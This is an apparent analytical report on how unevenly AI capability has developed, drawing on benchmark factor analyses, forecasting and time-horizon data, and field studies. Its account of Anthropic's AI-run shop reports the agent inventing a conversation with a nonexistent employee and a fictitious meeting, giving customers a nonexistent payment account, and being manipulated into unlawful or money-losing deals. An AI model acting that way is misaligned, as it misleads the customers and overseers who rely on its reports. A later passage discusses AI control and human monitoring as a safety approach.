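Epoch AI maintains an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it.

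Later studies found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten common benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that includes tests of professional work.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From a pool of 39 | About 50% |
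| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96, counting each reasoning setting separately | 12 | 79.4% |

The first figure may be lower because Epoch AI used more varied benchmarks, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and because it had to estimate many missing scores. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which would imply a share of about 75%. Scores on tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as scores on tests from the same category (0.79).

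Part of the factor comes from models improving over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, although tall ten-year-olds don't know many more words than short ones. Similarly, nearly every model from 2026 beats nearly every model from 2023 on any test, which makes all the tests correlate. Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, and the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did the same with a different version of factor analysis, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. Models released at about the same time therefore still tend to be good or bad at the same things, but less reliably than the unadjusted shares imply.

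#### What is left over

The second factor in Epoch AI's data was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer and comparatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the factor's name in the analysis, "Claudiness".

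Krakauer found two groups of tests beneath the general factor: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and primary-school word problems with short programming tasks. Once he removed the general factor, the correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign that the factor hides specialisation. But the method would produce a similar average for almost any models. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that looks strong on one test has to look weak on others. The average correlation is therefore near −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

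The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the first factor's share on four benchmarks, which dropped from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. The earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, and he accepts that four are too few to confirm a change. Zhu's leaderboard from July 2026 still has one dominant factor, so models do not seem to have become specialists.

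The smaller factors add some information. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, although the average did better with some prediction methods. A buyer who knows a model's average score therefore knows most of what they could learn about it from leaderboards.

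*ADELE technical blog* cites earlier studies of language models that found either one factor or three, and attributes the disagreement to the choice of tests and models. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, but AI benchmarks have no comparable coverage.

### Why a common factor can coexist with an uneven profile

These analyses compare models with other models, so they say nothing about whether models are ahead of people. An invented example shows how far the two questions can come apart:

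| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 |
| Average person | 30 | 90 |

The models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains 100% of the variance. Yet every model scores above the average person in mathematics and far below the average person on puzzles. Step 1 of the method removes this gap because it rescales each test by the models' own average and spread. The jaggedness index preserves the gap by comparing each score with human scores.

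Abilities that rise together can rise at very different speeds. In the example, each new model gains 20 points in mathematics and 10 in puzzles, so the sixth model after C would be the first to match people at the puzzles. The spread is wider in Krakauer's data, where scores on a general-knowledge exam rose by about 9 percentage points a year and scores on competition mathematics by about 34.

The method also cannot detect when every model lacks the same ability. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test drops out of the analysis. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. An analysis of models like these could find a strong general factor without showing that they all lacked this ability.

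### The ARC-AGI tests

The records of individual tests show how fast a known weakness can disappear. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

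OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Much smaller systems have improved too. In the yearly contest for programs that run without an internet connection, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These percentages are an uneven measure of ability, because a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues.

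ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game, and 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as they did. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported, in two posts on the new models, that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%.

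Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model, known as a harness. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness left the models' weights unchanged.

| Model | Games | Ordinary setup | Special setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.33% | 95.35% |
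| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% |

The 95.35% score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay the games that went badly and kept the better result. They also used public games, which they could study while designing the harness. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, recorded the Astra results itself, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (EconoTimes, 2026). Much of what looked like a missing ability in July therefore came from using the models poorly, and other people's software could supply what the models lacked.

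### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting is a useful comparison because nobody can train a model on the answers to questions about events that have not happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team.

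When the event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals were ahead. If they gave an event a 70% chance, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 57%, and a gap of 0.26 means the bots gave it 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores so far:

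| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The bots nearly caught up within a year of mid-2025, when extending the trend would have predicted a wider gap.

Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

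A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched elite human forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark relies on old human forecasts and that language models have not matched the company's forecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the client work is a small sample. It also points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. This is a fair limit on the result, because nobody yet knows whether AI or people are better at forecasting five years ahead.

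### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The estimate comes from a curve that relates success to task length:

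odds of success = e^(*β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *β* is about 0.6 for METR's software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

By November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about a working week, and the figure was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. But METR's tasks mostly come from software, machine learning and computer security. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine other sets of data to see whether the trend held elsewhere:

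- **Software, mathematics and science questions** had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months.
- **Using a computer by sight** had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing about as fast. Misplaced mouse clicks caused about three-quarters of the failures on one benchmark.
- **Tesla's self-driving system** was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of around 20 months.

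Computer use was therefore behind but improving at about the same rate. If two horizons both double every four months and one is 50 times shorter, the shorter one stays about two years behind. Self-driving was falling further behind. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for one that doubles every 20 months. The self-driving data cover only one carmaker, though, and METR found no domain in which progress had stopped.

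The time horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. The speed of the trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

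Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress in a domain with short horizons might be fast through the easy range and then slow down.

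### Abilities that have moved slowly

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included work that depends on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap, but not how fast it is changing, because there are no earlier scores on the same tasks.

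GPT-5 was no better at long-term memory in 2025 than GPT-4 had been in 2023. Mollick calls memory a weak spot that has improved very little and suggests the problem may be harder than researchers expect.

Epoch AI tested learning from experience more directly by having models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times. Players lose cards through "fatigue", which an expert keeps to about 0.6 per round, compared with 3.5 for random play. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 and did not get better at the basic tactics that would have reduced it.

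How far the models trail the expert depends on the measure. In fatigue, they had closed 48% of the gap between random play and the expert. In rounds played per day, which fatigue limits, they had closed only 25%, with 7.7 rounds compared with 5.3 for random play and 15 for the expert. The models' failure to learn to avoid the main danger is more telling, because a person who played 30 times would almost certainly learn to do so. The models tested were from the first half of 2026, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require learning, but within a single game, whereas an employee has to carry lessons from one month to the next.

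None of these records covers the skilled handling of objects. The factor analyses use tests that a model can take on a computer, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills, and METR notes that its benchmarks barely touch the key skills of nursing or management. The very rapid improvement in running robots is poor evidence of progress in handling objects, because running a half-marathon doesn't require a robot to grip anything.

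Slow progress so far does not guarantee slow progress later. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. Companies concentrate on such problems, and a fix can bring a lot of progress at once. In his example, AI systems used to make slides by writing code, with dull results, until image generators became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. Memory could improve in the same way. So many companies are working on it that its slow progress so far probably reflects real difficulty rather than neglect.

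### How the choice of tests distorts the record

Researchers build new tests where models fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Models scored near zero on whichever ARC-AGI test was newest in both May 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026 Coey judged that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was growing, because the best kept improving while the worst stayed well below human level. But the worst performance is measured on the hardest task for AI that anyone has found, and people keep looking for harder ones. It can therefore stay low for years, even if every weakness known today is fixed within two years.

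The same habit can make gaps seem to close faster than they usually do. A score that starts at 1% can hardly change except by rising. METR adds that people may choose to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, so the slowest areas may never get one. The ARC-AGI scores and the forecasting results are therefore good evidence that some wide gaps can close within two years, but like the dates for aircraft and birds, they cannot show how long a typical gap lasts.

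Developers also train their models on tasks like those in well-known tests, which can raise scores in a weak area without fixing the weakness in practice. METR expects most benchmarks to be easier than real work because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. Hidden questions reduce this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.78% on the hidden ones, although the hidden games may also have been harder. This objection applies least to the forecasting results, which show one of the largest improvements.

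#### Does fixing one weakness fix others?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

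The difference matters most for weaknesses that no benchmark covers. In the deep world they would shrink even if nobody noticed them, while in the contingent world they would remain until somebody found them and paid to fix them, so progress would depend on continued investment. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 are modest evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for it, though they might spend the money even if skills carried over well.

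Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its developer does not publish what it was trained on.

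## AI in use: field studies and the risks of uneven ability

Benchmarks leave out the customers, colleagues and unexpected events that fill much of a working day. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also observed AI systems doing real work, or tasks designed to closely resemble it.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The term "jagged frontier", as applied to AI, comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. At the time, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work (Harvard Business School, 2026). In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

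About half of the consultants worked on tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and then complete 18 tasks related to it, such as dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received quality grades more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved by 43%, while those in the upper half improved by 17%.

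The remaining consultants got a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. They had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with about 70% of those given only GPT-4 and about 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts.

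Because participants were assigned to groups at random, we can be fairly confident that access to GPT-4 caused the drop. But the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often consultants encounter such tasks. A leading model of late 2026 would probably solve the brand case, so the experiment is now more useful as evidence of how people behave when a good tool fails than of where tools fail today.

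### Later experiments

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a later field experiment on teamwork by some of the same researchers. Nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. All the tasks were of a kind that AI does well, so the experiment could not have detected the harm that appeared in the brand case.

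A similar pattern appeared in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. New agents improved most, while the most experienced got only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

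METR obtained a very different result with experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut the time by 20%.

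AI tools have improved a great deal since the 2025 study. When METR repeated the work, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, though developers may still misjudge their own speed.

### AI agents at OpenAI

The consultants and developers used AI as an assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how often the company's agents could finish research tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

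| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Coding is one of AI's strongest areas on benchmarks, so the low figure suggests that ability can be uneven even within a strong area. Much of the difference may be because monitoring mostly involves watching numbers and reporting problems, while code that serves models has to be fast, run on expensive hardware and fit a large existing system.

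METR's formula for time horizons lets us compare these figures with benchmark results. In the 2-to-4-hour band, the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the horizon of OpenAI's agents doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. The same calculation for the longer band gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. Both are close to the 3.6 months on METR's own tasks.

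However, the October figures imply a much lower 50% horizon, about two and a half hours compared with about a working week for the best models on METR's tasks. Part of this 16-fold difference comes from OpenAI's standard, which counts an agent that needed one hint as a failure. OpenAI may also estimate human working time differently. Even so, the comparison fits METR's warning that benchmarks are easier than real work.

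The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly. The Rundown AI points out another limitation, which is that the success charts in OpenAI's September report on the same subject exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

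It is also unclear how much the agents speed up research as a whole. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that available computing power had also grown substantially, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from agents. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work, and more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

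OpenAI evidently finds agents useful despite their failures. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. If failures do little harm and are easy to notice, a tool that succeeds less than half the time can still be worth a lot of money.

### Waymo's cars on city streets and freeways

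Failure is harder to tolerate on a road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

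These facts are compatible because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and closures where police direct traffic are rare. The freeway incidents would not appear in the crash figures, since nobody was injured. A regulator who looked only at injury crashes would have seen no reason to act, though someone who saw only a video of the car and the patrol officers might have thought the car drove worse than any human.

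The crash figures come from Waymo itself. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three over the distance Waymo analysed, which is too few for a firm comparison of deaths. Results from city streets are also weak evidence about freeways, where crashes are less frequent but happen at higher speeds.

The incidents also don't show what went wrong inside the cars. A car might enter a closed road because it misread the cones, because it recognised the closure but chose a bad route, or because nothing in its training resembled the scene. Each cause would need a different repair. A person who makes such a mistake is usually one careless or drunk driver among many, but Waymo's cars share their software, which is probably why several made the same mistake at the same place. A correction to that software can also reach every car. By 30 November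 Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a small shop takes many modest skills, and most adults could learn to do it. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, put the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of one at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It could search the web and keep notes, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

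Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

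Its strangest failure began on 31 March, when it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It stopped after inventing a meeting at which someone told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or exactly how it ended.

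#### The second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, access to what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also added one agent to design merchandise and another, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London.

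Anthropic found that fixed procedures were among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop even more per sale. Seymour Cash turned down over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems, so its review added little, just as a program adds little if it misses the same tumours as the doctor.

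Customers could still trick the agents. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, based on a few unsupported claims about a vote.

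#### Later rounds

Anthropic then lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. It handed an agent called Mona the lease, budget and management of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a successful first two weeks. But a September visitor to its AI-run shop in San Francisco found no customers, nothing useful on sale and mounting losses, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A café sells things people want every day, and some customers may have come because an AI was in charge, so the difference between the two businesses could have little to do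 with the agents' abilities.

The comparison between the two phases at Anthropic has the same difficulty. The model, tools, instructions and colleagues all changed, and the company adjusted the system throughout. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of begging for discounts. To separate even the effects of the new model, tools and procedures, Anthropic would have needed eight shops, one for each combination of old and new. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures occurred because training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend rather than a merchant. The mistakes fit this explanation well, but nobody tested it by running the same shop with a model trained differently.

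The experiment also had no human baseline. A student running the shop would surely have taken the $100 for the soft drinks, but might have agreed to the onion contract, since few people have heard of the law against it.

### Trust that spreads from one task to the next

These cases suggest several ways an uneven system can do more harm than people would expect from its average performance. One is that people who see a system do something impressive assume it can do similar things. This assumption is usually right about people, such as the law graduate who has passed the bar exam.

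In the consultants' experiment, graders gave recommendations written with GPT-4 higher marks for quality even when the recommended brand was wrong. Such a recommendation could have misled a manager, who would have seen better writing and no warning that the answer was less likely to be right. The introduction to prompts did not protect the consultants who received it from making these errors, and may have made them more confident.

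The experiment did not measure what the consultants believed about GPT-4, so other explanations are possible. They may have doubted the answer but accepted it to save effort, or GPT-4's analysis of the spreadsheet may have drawn their attention away from the interviews. These explanations need different remedies, since a warning about GPT-4's limits would help people who trust it too much but not people who are trying to save effort.

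Experience with an AI system may not correct people's misjudgments of it. The developers in METR's study had just spent hours on the tasks, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Similarly, a passenger who has taken a hundred smooth Waymo rides has learned almost nothing about how the car will behave at a police roadblock.

Generalising from one success to another works most of the time, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. That reliability makes the habit harder to drop in the rare cases where it fails. People can learn a system's weaknesses when they have a reason to look for them, as Anthropic's employees did when they found out how to get free snacks from one.

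### One weak step in ten

A job with several steps can fail because of a single weak one. If every step has to succeed, and the chance of success at one does not depend on the others, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the individual chances. For a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time at nine steps and 60% of the time at the tenth:

0.999⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 0.595

A system with nine strong steps and one weak step finishes 59.5% of its jobs. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this only to 60%, but raising the weak step to 90% would raise it to 89%. Similarly, running robots in 2024 had excellent parts but did not run well.

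The average chance of success across the ten steps is 95.9%, which hides the problem. A system that succeeded 95.9% of the time at every step would finish 65.9% of its jobs. For a given average, the chance of finishing a job is always highest when every step is equally likely to succeed, so unevenness by itself lowers the success rate of a system working alone.

The comparison reverses when a person helps. Suppose someone checks one step of each job and corrects nine out of ten mistakes in that step.

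| System | Working alone | With one step checked |
|---|---|---|
| Even: 95.9% at every step | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Uneven, and the person checks the weak step | 59.5% | 95.1% |
| Uneven, and the person picks a step at random | 59.5% | About 63% on average |

An uneven system therefore works better with people than an even one does if they know where it is weak; otherwise it is worse, with or without help.

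Real jobs rarely fit the formula exactly. An agent that notices a failure can try again, and a second independent attempt raises a 60% chance of success to 84%. But second attempts are often not independent. The Go programs that lost their encircled stones would have lost them again in the next game, and Claudius went back to offering discount codes. Some steps also matter less than others, since a shop can survive a late delivery of snacks.

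Mollick describes a bottleneck of this kind in medical research. Cochrane reviews combine all the good studies on a medical question, and each one takes a team many months. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of them in two days, which they equated to about 12 years of ordinary work. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data, as reviewers routinely do. Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle these cases.

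His conclusion depends on the standard readers demand. The missing files and data accounted for less than 1% of the errors, and human reviewers make errors too. If the review is already better than a human one, a hospital could reasonably use it as it is. Opening files and sending emails also depend more on access than on ability, and many agents can now do both. The example is better evidence that a small obstacle can delay automation than that it will prevent it.

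Some bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. Mollick points out that finding promising drugs faster does not shorten clinical trials, and that the US Food and Drug Administration requires people to review each application. Better models would not remove either delay, though they might shorten some of the paperwork.

### One strong ability

When a harmful task has several steps, an AI system's weakness at one of them protects people. But some harms require only one ability, and a system with that ability can be dangerous even if it does everything else badly.

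AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, and this ability can outpace the work of fixing them. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Repairs take longer because someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a correction, make sure it breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it.

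Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws that AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. A criminal with a similar model might also find any of the others.

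The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Many reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating its entry. Companies with enough staff can fix flaws quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a small library doesn't have that help. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, on the Krebs on Security site, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year.

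So far attackers have exploited roughly 1.4% of recorded flaws, about the same share as before. That is mildly reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws has still about doubled because the total has doubled. We can't tell from this whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more overall, because many of the newly recorded flaws existed for years and someone might have exploited them unnoticed.

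AI that repairs software as well as it finds flaws would relieve much of the pressure, and flaws have to be found before they can be fixed. The danger is greatest while flaws are easy to find but fixing them still needs scarce experts. Toner concludes more generally that the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power, who feels threatened and who can respond, so two futures that end with the same level of AI could go very differently before then.

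### When weak spots help

The same weaknesses can also make AI safer. If an agent cannot finish a job alone, a person sees the work before it takes effect. Claudius had no access to a payment system for buying stock, so a human had to approve every purchase. An AI system that forgets what it did last week would struggle to carry out a harmful plan that takes months. One with no hands needs people to build or move anything.

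Toner suggests that lasting combinations of people and AI would be a good sign for AI control, a safety approach in which developers use people and other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful system rather than assume it has good aims. This is easier while the system still depends on those people and other AI systems for part of its work.

Weak spots that would stop an AI system acting alone do less to prevent deliberate misuse. A criminal can use the system for what it does well and supply whatever it lacks, just as Andon Labs' staff did physical work for Claudius. For example, if a model can find a way into a company's network but cannot work out whom to blackmail or how to collect the money, its user may know both.

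Keeping people involved also works only if they have time, knowledge and some reason to disagree. The consultants who used AI had the interview notes and still did worse than colleagues without AI. Toner tentatively suggests that people may remain in many positions of power while relying increasingly on AI advice. If that advice is excellent on most subjects and poor on a few, leaders may go wrong on those few, and their formal authority will not help them notice.

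Organisations can arrange work to make this less likely. Dell'Acqua and colleagues noticed that some successful consultants divided a project into parts, giving GPT-4 the ones it did well and doing the rest themselves. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver so that the shop could add logos to tungsten cubes itself, which made them easier to sell at a profit. On a much larger scale, Waymo stopped using its cars where they had failed and kept them on city streets, where their record was good.

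Toner thinks the advantage will go to organisations that reorganise quickly, especially new ones with fewer old habits. A company that waits for a "drop-in" AI worker with no weaknesses may find that its competitors have long since changed how they work. But reorganising can harm other people, such as new employees, who lose the easy work they used to learn from if a firm gives all its routine cases to AI.

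A weakness in AI can protect people only until it is fixed, and Mollick expects little warning when companies remove a bottleneck. A hospital might welcome the improvement, but a government that had relied on AI being unable to plan an attack would not. Several AI companies have therefore written capability thresholds into their safety policies, so that a dangerous ability triggers stronger precautions even if the model is still bad at other tasks, such as running a shop.

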